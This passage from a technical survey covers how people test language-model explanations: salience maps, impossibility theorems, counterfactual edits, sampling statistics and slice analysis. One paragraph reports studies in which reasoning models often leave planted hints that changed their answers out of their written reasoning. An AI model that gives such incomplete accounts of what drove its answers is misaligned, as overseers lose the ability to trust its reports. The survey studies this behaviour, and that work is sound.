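| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients (mask baseline for BERT, unknown-word baseline for LSTM) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The crudest method worked best on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the planted tokens in most of the two-token cases. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking the gradient's length cut precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did no better on BERT than gradient times input.

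These results come from old models, but Tenney and colleagues cite them in support of using the gradient norm in Sequence Salience, which runs on generative models. If the ranking of methods can reverse between an LSTM and BERT, there is little reason to assume that it holds for a chat model.

Different methods often disagree about which words counted most. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts news texts by topic and compared the 11 highest-scoring words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, under 10% of the top places held the same word, only a little better than the roughly 2% expected from two random orderings of 44 words. This comparison is strict because a word must have the same rank in both lists to count as a match. When order was ignored, the gradient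 and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, against 25% by chance. Of 25 data scientists the team interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements in their own work.

The methods measure different things, as in the toy case, so disagreement alone doesn't prove any of them wrong. But a user who hasn't decided what to measure may keep the map that fits their hunch.

### The impossibility theorems

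In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined the common practice of using the scores to infer what the model would do if a feature of the input changed. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when *F* is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

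The difficulty appears even with a single input. The functions *F*(*x*) = *x* and *G*(*x*) = 3*x* − 2*x*² are both 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and both 1 at the input *x* = 1, so completeness forces a score of 1 in each case. But at *x* = 1, *F* has a slope of 1 and *G* has a slope of −1. The score measures how far the output has risen from the baseline. It doesn't show whether increasing *x* further would raise the output, although many people read a positive score that way.

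The general theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over a continuous interval around its present value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include one that behaves in any way the user might want to test inside the interval and follows a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually qualify.

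Suppose the user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, and sees only the scores. Then for any rule the user might apply,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out in a model that doesn't. Each is taken for the least favourable model. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better than guessing.

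This is a worst-case result, and the methods may be more accurate on a particular trained network. On a linear model, all the usual methods give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The experiments did not include text. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes, but replacing a word is usually too large a change.

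*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that even for much simpler functions, one group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail, while scores for whole groups can succeed. In the toy case, this would mean giving *x*₁ and *x*₂ a joint score of 6 without dividing it between them.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to state exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. A reliable answer can take many runs. With ten features, they calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a better than 90% chance of noticing that a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. But a user who suspects one word can often learn enough from a few edits. Tenney and colleagues also used edits to follow up the salience map of their gangster-movie sentence.

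### Validating a method for one task

Defenders of salience maps reply that a method can work well for a particular task even if it fails in general. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this case against the randomisation tests. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, the map of an untrained network may well highlight the digit, and so should the map of a trained one. The two maps may therefore look alike because of the picture, not because of a flaw in the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map was known. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which had failed the earlier tests, both highlighted only the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in an untrained one.

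The reply is reasonable and consistent with the impossibility theorems, which rule out a guarantee over all models. A test with planted shortcuts measures one method on one kind of model, and a method can do well, as the gradient norm did on BERT. But users need to run such a test on a model close to their own, with a planted problem like the one they are looking for, which is hard when they don't know what that problem is. Bastings and colleagues planted only one or two specific tokens, and they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

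### Large models and written reasoning

Much of the recent testing on large generative models relies on deletion, which requires no retraining. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses two such tests on models with up to 32 billion weights. The disruption test replaces the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, which should make the correct next token much less probable. In the recovery test, all the other embeddings are replaced instead, and the probability should stay high. In both tests, the probability may fall because an input full of zeroed embeddings is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because the missing words mattered. The tests probably also favor methods that themselves work by deleting tokens, such as LIME.

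Reasoning models raise another difficulty because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the prompt influences the answer through these steps, a map that treats them as fixed text will understate the prompt's influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method, CAGE, that links each generated token to the tokens before it and follows the links from the answer back to the prompt. The researchers compared CAGE with the usual practice of reading off the answer's scores directly, using five salience methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion weights. CAGE was more faithful in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11% overall and 16% on mathematics problems. The researchers again measured faithfulness by altering the input, so the results show that CAGE is better than the usual practice, but not how accurate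 its maps are.

Some tools report a different kind of faithfulness, which is how well a written description matches the salience map. ELIA uses a second model to describe heatmaps in words, then checks each statement against the underlying scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* reports that between 87% and 92% of the statements about salience maps passed, depending on the method. A perfect description of a misleading map would still score 100%.

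It would be simpler to ask the model what it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a model a question together with outside information that points to an answer, then asks it to list the pieces that influenced its answer. An omission is a piece that influenced the answer but is missing from the list, and a false attribution is a listed piece that had no influence. The overall score is one minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always replies "none" gets 50%, because it omits every real influence but makes no false attributions. The paper reports that training on counterfactual examples makes these lists more accurate.

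Without such training, models often leave out what influenced them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted hint in as few as 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with up to 685 billion parameters. He inserted six kinds of hint into 498 multiple-choice questions and checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning when the hint changed its answer. The rate of acknowledgment varied with the model's design, its training and the type of hint. A hint that changes the answer is a known cause, much like the planted tokens in the BERT experiments, so the same questions could test whether a salience map of a reasoning model ranks the hint near the top.

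## Counterfactual edits: changing the input and comparing the output

A counterfactual edit is a controlled change to a model's input. The user runs the model on the original text *x* and the edited text *x*′, then compares the outputs, *F*(*x*) and *F*(*x*′). Deleting "not" from the gangster-movie review was one such edit. Because the model processes the edited text, the comparison doesn't depend on the assumptions behind any salience method. It is hard to tell what caused a difference, though, because most edits change more than the user intended, and many models answer the same text differently from one run to the next.

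### What counts as a counterfactual edit

A salience score estimates how much a word matters in the original input, and an edit can contradict that estimate. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, examined a classifier that decides whether two questions are duplicates. It was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low weight, yet replacing it with "woman" flipped the prediction. SHAP gave "in depression" a high weight, but changing the end of the question to "who is suicidal" didn't change the prediction. SHAP only masks words, so it doesn't test natural replacements such as "woman".

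An adversarial attack is a search for a change to the input that alters the model's answer but not the correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call this "almost the methodological opposite" of their own edits, which change the correct answer to see whether the model's answer changes to match. People make counterfactual edits to learn what effect, if any, one particular change has, whereas an attacker will use any change that works.

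In causal theory, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case. For example, after a chatbot refuses a request, the user might ask whether that reply would have been different if the request had been worded differently. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, discusses how to answer such questions for a model that chooses its words partly at random. An existing method represents the model as deterministic, and Beckers objects that this isn't how such models are meant to work. Running an edited prompt shows how the model tends to respond to the new text, but doesn't answer the question about the past reply.

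Steering is different again, because it changes the model's activations and leaves the text alone.

Many researchers use "counterfactual" only for edits that flip the prediction, as when a bank explains that it would have approved a loan $16,000 smaller. But edits that leave the prediction unchanged can be just as informative. When Wu and colleagues changed "It is great for kids" to "It is great for no one", a sentiment classifier still labelled the sentence positive.

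### What a good edit needs

A good edit is small, reads like natural text, changes only the property in question and has a known effect on the correct answer.

Small edits leave fewer possible explanations for a change in the output. Researchers measure the size of an edit by counting the changed tokens or characters, or by comparing the embeddings of the two texts. Fluency also matters because a model may process garbled text quite differently from ordinary text. Polyjuice discards an edited text if its log-probability under GPT-2 is more than 10 points below the original's.

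The user also needs to know the correct answer for the edited text, because a change in the model's answer can be right or wrong. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", which should change a sentiment classifier's answer. Without the correct answer, the user learns only that the model is sensitive to the edit.

Changing only the intended property is the hardest of these conditions to meet, and sometimes an edit can't meet it at all.

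### How tools make edits

Editing by hand, as in LIT's editor, gives the most control. *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) presents a faster way to compare edited inputs for BERT-style models. The user writes a sentence once, with a blank for the model to fill and a slot for the subject. The tool puts each subject from a list into the slot and shows the predictions side by side.

However, people tend to try the obvious edits. Wu and colleagues gave 13 graduate students the duplicate-question classifier with its SHAP scores and let them write up to ten edits per example. 84% of these edits changed a token in the top 15% by weight. The students then predicted the classifier's answers to new edits, and they were wrong 45% of the time on those that Polyjuice had selected for contradicting the SHAP scores. That is close to guessing, but because of the selection, it overstates how little they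 understood in general. One student had seen that replacing "help" with "play with" changed the answer and wrongly assumed that replacing it with "find" would too. *AutoCAD* (2022) warns that when people rewrite training examples by hand, their edits also lack variety, which can strengthen the misleading patterns the edits were supposed to remove.

Word substitution applies a rule such as "great → terrible" to every selected sentence. This is fast, but the rule applies regardless of context, so "a great deal of time" becomes "a terrible deal of time". Back-translation usually produces a paraphrase, so the correct answer should stay the same. But the user can't choose what changes, and a translation error may alter the meaning. Tenney and colleagues also let users retrieve similar sentences from a dataset. These sentences are real text, but they tend to differ from the original in several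 ways at once.

Other tools delete or mask words until the prediction flips. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this approach to generated text. The software replaces each word of a prompt in turn with underscores, generates several replies, and uses a classifier to score them for a characteristic such as negative sentiment. If masking a word moves the overall score past a threshold, that word is an explanation. The software then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first. For "Create a horrible short story about a dog", the explanation is "horrible". Across 100 runs without that word, the average sentiment of GPT-2's stories rose above zero, although many were still negative.

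#### HotFlip

HotFlip uses the gradient to choose a replacement. Let *J* be the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Replacing token *a* at position *i* with token *b* changes the embedding there from *e*(*a*) to *e*(*b*), so to a first approximation

change in *J* ≈ (*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)) · ∇ᵢ*J*

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the loss gradient is (2, −1). Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1) should raise the loss by 2, and moving to (1, 3) should lower it by 2. HotFlip picks the swap with the largest predicted rise. It ranks every possible swap using just one forward and one backward pass. A 20-word sentence with a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 600,000 possible swaps, and checking each one directly would take a separate run. To change several tokens, HotFlip repeats the step and keeps the most promising partial edits.

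Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip as an attack, mainly on models that read text one character at a time. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto moved one classifier from 57% "World" to 95% "Sci/Tech". For whole words, they had to stop HotFlip from replacing "good" with "bad". They required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they excluded very common words such as "the". *OutFlip* (2021) writes the first two restrictions into the formula. With all three restrictions, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 successful edits of one or two words, 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right. Not all of these edits are natural, such as the one that changes "exudes none of the charm" to "infuses none of the charm".

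The approximation is unreliable for a change as large as a new word, so the formula is best used to shortlist edits to run on the model.

#### Polyjuice and its successors

Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user can mark where to change a sentence and choose one of eight kinds of change, including negation, insertion and quantity. Given "A dog is embraced by the woman", the quantity setting produces "Three dogs are embraced by the woman". Crowd workers judged 76% to 86% of its edits, depending on the dataset, likely to have been written by a native speaker. A person still has to supply the correct answer for each new sentence, which took a median of 10 seconds. In an earlier project, people took about two minutes to write such an edit from scratch.

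Newer methods use a general-purpose language model to edit the text and allow it several attempts. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), the editing model rewrites a text, the software checks whether the classifier's prediction has flipped, and if not, the editor gets feedback and tries again. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and BERT as the classifier, iFlip flipped 90% of news-topic predictions when the editor wrote its own feedback, compared with 42% for a method that makes only one attempt. But iFlip's edited articles were also less similar to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.53 instead of 0.71. Turning a story about an election into a sports story means rewriting much of it, and the classifier should then change its label. A high flip rate is therefore good evidence that the editor works, but weak evidence about what the classifier relies on.

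Researchers also ask models to edit their own inputs. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels a text, makes a minimal edit that should change the label, and then labels the edited text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that such edits are unreliable. It also requires a new context window for the second labeling, because the model's earlier answer could otherwise influence the new one.

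### From single edits to test suites

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a procedure and software package for turning an idea for a test into hundreds of cases. The user goes through a list of capabilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test consists of simple new sentences with known answers. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" and every other combination.
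- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. The model fails if its prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the output a known way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive.

The last two types are counterfactual edits, and they work on unlabelled text because they only compare the model's predictions with each other.

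In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the location swaps, and adding a negative phrase noticeably raised its score in 34.6% of cases. A BERT classifier correctly labeled 91.5% of the sentences with negation in the dataset from LIT's gangster-movie example, but it failed 84.8% of simple test sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." This is another reason to doubt the perfect score on 56 sentences with "not" in that example.

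Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a user study in which eighteen people with at least intermediate experience had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. One third had no help, one third had the list of capabilities, and one third had the list plus the templates and suggested words. The table gives averages per person.

| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
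| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants found most of the extra bugs because of the list, a page of reminders that needs no software. Templates multiplied the number of cases by 40 but added less than one bug per person, well within the variation between participants. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, although a new rater's totals were nearly the same. The study is also indirect evidence about edits, because everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests to save time.

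A separate session with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service did include edits. In about five hours, the team came up with about 30 tests, implemented about 20 of them with help, and found many previously unknown bugs in a product it already tested extensively.

In Gardner and colleagues' method, an expert takes an example from an existing test set and makes a few small changes, most of which alter the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and the model is consistent on the set only if it gets all of them right. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. People scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder.

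A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of sentences, had to attach "with" to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". It was consistent on only 17.3% of sets of such sentences, which suggests that it made little use of the words after "with".

Gardner and colleagues want experts to write the edits without seeing the model's output, because otherwise the edits become tailored to the quirks of one model. LIT makes this difficult because it shows the new prediction as soon as the user makes an edit, but a user can get around this by writing all the edits before running any. Even then, a contrast set can prove only that a model fails, since a model that passes may still fail on edits that nobody thought of.

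### When an edit changes more than one thing

Replacing "he" with "she" in a sentence about a surgeon changes the surgeon's gender. It probably also makes the sentence less common in the training data. If the model's prediction changes, either difference could be the reason.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that every edit has this problem, because a property such as gender can reach the model only through particular words. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed 14.1% of its answers, about seven fewer, when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, so the first result is weak evidence of bias on its own.

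One method compares each edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes the same share of the tokens. It was tested on MedPerturb, a set of clinical cases on which earlier researchers had reported that models were sensitive to the patient's gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the conventional 5% threshold. The method did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it isn't too strict to find any effect.

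Gender can still matter when the flip rates are equal, because the gender swap might push answers consistently one way while paraphrases change them in random directions. Yang and colleagues therefore also test the direction of the change where they have reason to expect a particular one. They recommend comparing probabilities as well, because a drop from 95% to 85% isn't counted as a flip.

Removing "not" can make a sentence ungrammatical. The edit worked on the gangster-movie sentence, but it turns "whether or not you like jazz" into "whether or you like jazz", which hardly ever occurs in real text. The model's response to such a string mainly shows how it handles broken sentences.

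A model can handle edited inputs very differently from normal ones. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still picked the right phrase from the passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's scores fell from 81 out of 100 on the original questions to 32 on the shortened ones.

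Some deletions of this kind reveal a real flaw. One passage said where two football teams had practised, and the model still gave the right place for the Broncos after "Broncos" was deleted from the question, so it can't have needed the name. But when only "did" remains, the result is poor evidence of how the model reads a full question.

The best precaution is to make the same change in meaning with several different edits. For "I did not enjoy it", the user could delete "not", replace it with "really", and rewrite the sentence as "I enjoyed it". If the prediction changes in the same way each time, odd wording is unlikely to be the cause.

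### Models that sample their answers

A classifier normally gives the same probabilities for the same input, so one run of each version is enough. Running the same prompt again on a chat model may change the answer.

Suppose a model answers yes with probability *p* before an edit and *q* after it. If the user runs each version once, the two answers differ with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

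With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, the answers before and after the edit differ with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. Two runs of the unedited prompt differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A user who sees the answer change has therefore learned almost nothing about the edit's effect, even though the edit lowered the probability of a yes from 0.6 to 0.5.

Counting how often the answer changes over many pairs doesn't help much in measuring an edit's effect. If a model answers yes 60% of the time, two sampled answers to the same unedited prompt differ in 48% of pairs. When an edit lowers the rate of yes to 50%, the original and edited prompts give different answers in 50% of pairs, which is hardly more. If the edit instead raises the rate to 70%, the answers differ in 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of pairs, which is less often than with no edit. The user should compare the rate of yes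 before and after the edit.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but it also hides the effect of an edit that moves the probability of "yes" from 60% to 51%, since the model would answer "yes" both times. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly is better, if the model's provider reveals them. This works less well for a model that reasons in writing first, because the final probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to produce.

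*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a permutation test for longer replies. The user generates *k* replies to each version of the prompt and converts them to embeddings. The software measures how similar the original replies are to each other and to the replies after the edit. It then shuffles all 2*k* replies into two random groups many times and counts how often the random groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. If they rarely do, the edit probably had an effect. The test can detect only differences that the embeddings capture, and the user has to choose *k*.

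### How many samples and edits a claim needs

The number of runs needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. The table gives approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, assuming the runs are independent.

| Real effect | Runs needed |
| --- | --- |
| Rate of yes on one prompt falls from 60% to 20% | 23 of each version |
| Rate of yes on one prompt falls from 60% to 50% | 390 of each version |
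| Edit flips 15% of answers, harmless paraphrase flips 10% | 690 prompts with both changes |
| Edit flips 14.9% of answers, harmless paraphrase flips 14.1% | 30,000 prompts with both changes |

The last row uses the flip rates from the medical exam questions. With 919 questions, Yang and colleagues could rule out a large extra effect of gender but not a small one.

Goethals and colleagues generate ten replies per version of a prompt, or 100 when the characteristic is toxicity. Ten replies are enough to detect only large effects, and their software searches over many words, which makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a ten-word prompt leads to slanted text 60% of the time, and masking any one word doesn't change that rate. If the software masks each word in turn and generates ten replies each time, there is an 84% chance that masking at least one word will seem to lower the rate to 40% or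 less. The user should therefore generate new replies to retest any word the search finds.

Running one prompt many times doesn't show whether the result holds for other prompts. Wu and colleagues noticed that a model for judging whether one sentence follows from another treated "isn't looking" as a contradiction but "is not looking" as neutral. When they added negations to 895 other examples, both forms produced a contradiction about 43% of the time. Starting the sentence with "No", as in "No woman is looking", had a more consistent effect, producing a contradiction 93% of the time. To support a general claim with 400 runs of each version, a user should usually run 400 prompts once each rather than ten prompts 40 times each, because extra samples don't average out the differences between prompts.

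To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the user needs about 300 edits in a row without a failure, and those edits must be a random sample of the cases the claim covers. The 198 cases that a CheckList template produces are not such a sample, because they all share one sentence structure.

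## Slices: measuring a model on chosen subsets of data

A slice is a subset of the data that the user selects by some property in order to measure the model on it separately. Overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 film reviews right but gets 30 of the 40 sarcastic ones wrong. Its accuracy on sarcastic reviews is only 25%, yet fixing all 30 errors would raise its overall accuracy only from 95% to 98%.

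### Ways to make a slice

The easiest slices to define use a field already in the dataset, such as the genre field in LIT's entailment example. A text search doesn't need such a field, but it finds only examples containing wording that the user thought to type.

Errudite, the 2019 error-analysis tool, has a query language for combining conditions. To study whether rival answers cause BiDAF to make errors, a user can select questions whose right answer is a person, whose passage names another person, and which the model got wrong. To calculate accuracy, the user drops the last condition so that the slice also includes questions the model got right. Because the slice is defined by a written rule, other people can apply it to new data or a newer model.

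LIT users can also select points in a plot, either by drawing a loop around a cluster of embeddings or by choosing a range in the scalar plot, which arranges examples by a number such as the model's score. This is quick, but users who draw a loop still have to work out what the selected examples have in common. Selecting by the model's score can also mislead. A classifier's accuracy is usually low on the examples where it is least confident, whatever they are about, so low accuracy there does little to identify the cause.

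Users can also split the data by several properties at once, and the number of slices multiplies quickly. Ten genres, three labels and two lengths make 60 slices, so a dataset of 1,200 examples would have an average of 20 in each.

A difference between slices doesn't prove that the property that defines them caused it. If reviews containing "not" are longer than other reviews, a model could do worse on them because of their length. The user can compare them with reviews of similar length that don't contain "not", or use counterfactual pairs, which keep most of the sentence the same.

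### LIT's study of gender and occupations

Coreference is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash", the pronoun refers to the customer, and it still does if "she" replaces "he". *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduces Winogender, a dataset of sentences like this. It has two sentence templates for each of 60 occupations, one where the pronoun refers to the worker and one where it refers to someone else. Each template is filled in with two ways of naming the other person and three pronouns (male, female and neutral), which gives 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences.

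Tenney and colleagues loaded Winogender into LIT with a coreference model and added US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on the share of women in each occupation. They used the scalar plot to select occupations in which under 25% of workers are women. Then they split the results by pronoun and by whether the right answer was the worker or the other person. When the right answer was the worker, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5%.

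*Gender Bias in Coreference*, a Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial on the same case, gives 91% and 37% instead, with an overall accuracy of about 63%. The tutorial doesn't explain why its first figure differs from the paper's.

Neither account gives the size of the slices in its text, but the percentages narrow it down. The male and female sentences come from the same templates, so the two slices should be the same size. Winogender has at most 120 sentences per pronoun in which the worker is the right answer, and a slice that small can score 37.5% only if its size is a multiple of eight. No whole number of correct answers out of 8 or 16 comes to 83%, so the smallest size that fits both figures is 24 sentences per pronoun, with 20 correct for male pronouns and 9 for female ones. If that is the real size, the gap between the paper's 83% and the tutorial's 91% is about two sentences.

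### How uncertain a small slice is

Inspection tools seldom show how uncertain an accuracy figure is. For a slice of *n* examples with measured accuracy *p*, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range that will contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The "true accuracy" is what the model would score on an unlimited number of similar examples. For a measured accuracy of 37.5%, the range of plausible true accuracies depends heavily on the size of the slice.

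| Examples in the slice | Correct | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3 | 14% to 69% |
| 24 | 9 | 21% to 57% |
| 80 | 30 | 28% to 48% |

With eight examples, the model could be anywhere from terrible to fairly good. With 24, the interval for male pronouns is 64% to 93%, which doesn't overlap the interval for female pronouns, so the difference is probably real.

A paired comparison is even better, because every male sentence has a matching female one. Only pairs where the model gets exactly one version right count toward the difference. If the totals are 20 and 9 out of 24, the weakest evidence consistent with them is 15 pairs where only the male version was right and 4 where only the female version was. If the pronoun made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. So LIT's finding holds up fairly well even at the smallest possible size. However,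 the calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful if the same occupation appears twice with almost the same wording.

It is less clear that stereotypes about occupations are the cause. A model that handled female pronouns badly everywhere would also do badly on this slice. Two further slices would help separate the explanations. If stereotypes are the cause, the model should do better with female pronouns when the right answer is the worker in a mostly female occupation. It should do worse with male pronouns when the occupation is mostly male and the right answer is the *other* person, because it will tend to link "he" to the worker. LIT users can check both in the same metrics table. Evidence from outside LIT also supports the stereotype explanation. Rudinger and colleagues found gender bias in three publicly available coreference systems and showed that it correlated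 with real-world gender statistics.

### Looking at many slices

Suppose a model is equally good on all kinds of input, and a user tests *m* independent slices for a difference at the usual 5% level. The probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

With 20 slices this is 64%, and with the 60 slices from crossing genre, label and length it is 95%.

The worst slice will also look worse than it is. If a model's true accuracy is 80% everywhere and the user looks at 20 slices of 25 examples each, the lowest score will average about 64%. A developer who then collects more training data for that slice and tests again on new examples will probably see accuracy rise to about 80%, and may credit the new data.

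People who explore data visually have the same problem, and they rarely keep count of their comparisons. In 2018, Zgraggen and colleagues asked people to explore synthetic datasets in which the researchers knew which patterns were real. Many of the patterns people reported were false. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) reports a questionnaire of 27 machine-learning practitioners and researchers, in which one concern was that people who steer a model's training with visualizations might "fish" for the results they want.

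One remedy is a stricter test. With 20 slices, requiring a significance level of 0.25% for each keeps the total risk of a false alarm at about 5%. But the user has to count every slice they looked at, including any they glanced at and forgot.

A simpler remedy is to test on fresh data. The user sets aside half of the examples before exploring. After finding a suspicious slice in the other half, they write down the rule that defines it and measure the model once on the matching examples they set aside. The LIT tutorial comes close to this, perhaps by accident. Its hypothesis came from a sentence about a technician. Technicians are 40% female in the Bureau's figures, so that sentence was not in the slice the tutorial used to test the hypothesis.

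Collecting fresh data for a rare slice can take a lot of work. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in general but 70% accurate on a slice. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference, the user needs about 140 new examples from the slice. If the slice makes up 2% of the data, the user has to collect about 7,000 new examples to get that many. For a small hand-written dataset such as Winogender, someone has to write new sentences.

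### Algorithms that propose slices

A user can only search for weaknesses they have thought of. Slice discovery algorithms look for groups of examples on which the model makes many errors. Slice Finder (2019) searches through combinations of properties already recorded in the dataset, so each slice comes with a description. Domino (2022) clusters examples by their embeddings and takes the model's errors into account, so it tends to produce groups of similar examples with a high error rate. It doesn't need recorded properties, but a person then has to look at each group and work out what its examples have in common.

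In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can correctly describe where a model underperforms by looking at groups of photographs. They trained an image model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, on five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of photographs in which the model had missed the object. For each group, the student described in words where the model underperformed, for example "broccoli on pizza".

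The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description and measured the model on them. They counted the description as correct if

accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on matching photographs > 20 percentage points.

They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the 20 photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fit the student's description (average) |
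| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore helped, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on it were wrong, and a developer who acted on one of those would be trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

The study found no sign that a slice is more useful when its members obviously belong together, as earlier researchers had often assumed. Students' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs from an algorithm were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms.

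Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences and the model misses 20 of them. An algorithm that looks for groups of similar photographs with many errors might return exactly those 20. The user would conclude that the model can't detect giraffes behind fences, although it succeeds on 90% of the photographs.

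People also disagreed about what they saw. The three students who looked at each group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and three different descriptions for 30%. The task is probably harder with text, since people can take in 20 photographs at a glance but have to read 20 paragraphs. As with slices found by hand, the remedy is to turn the description into a rule, collect all the examples that match it, including those the model got right, and measure again.

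### Comparing replies that have no right answer

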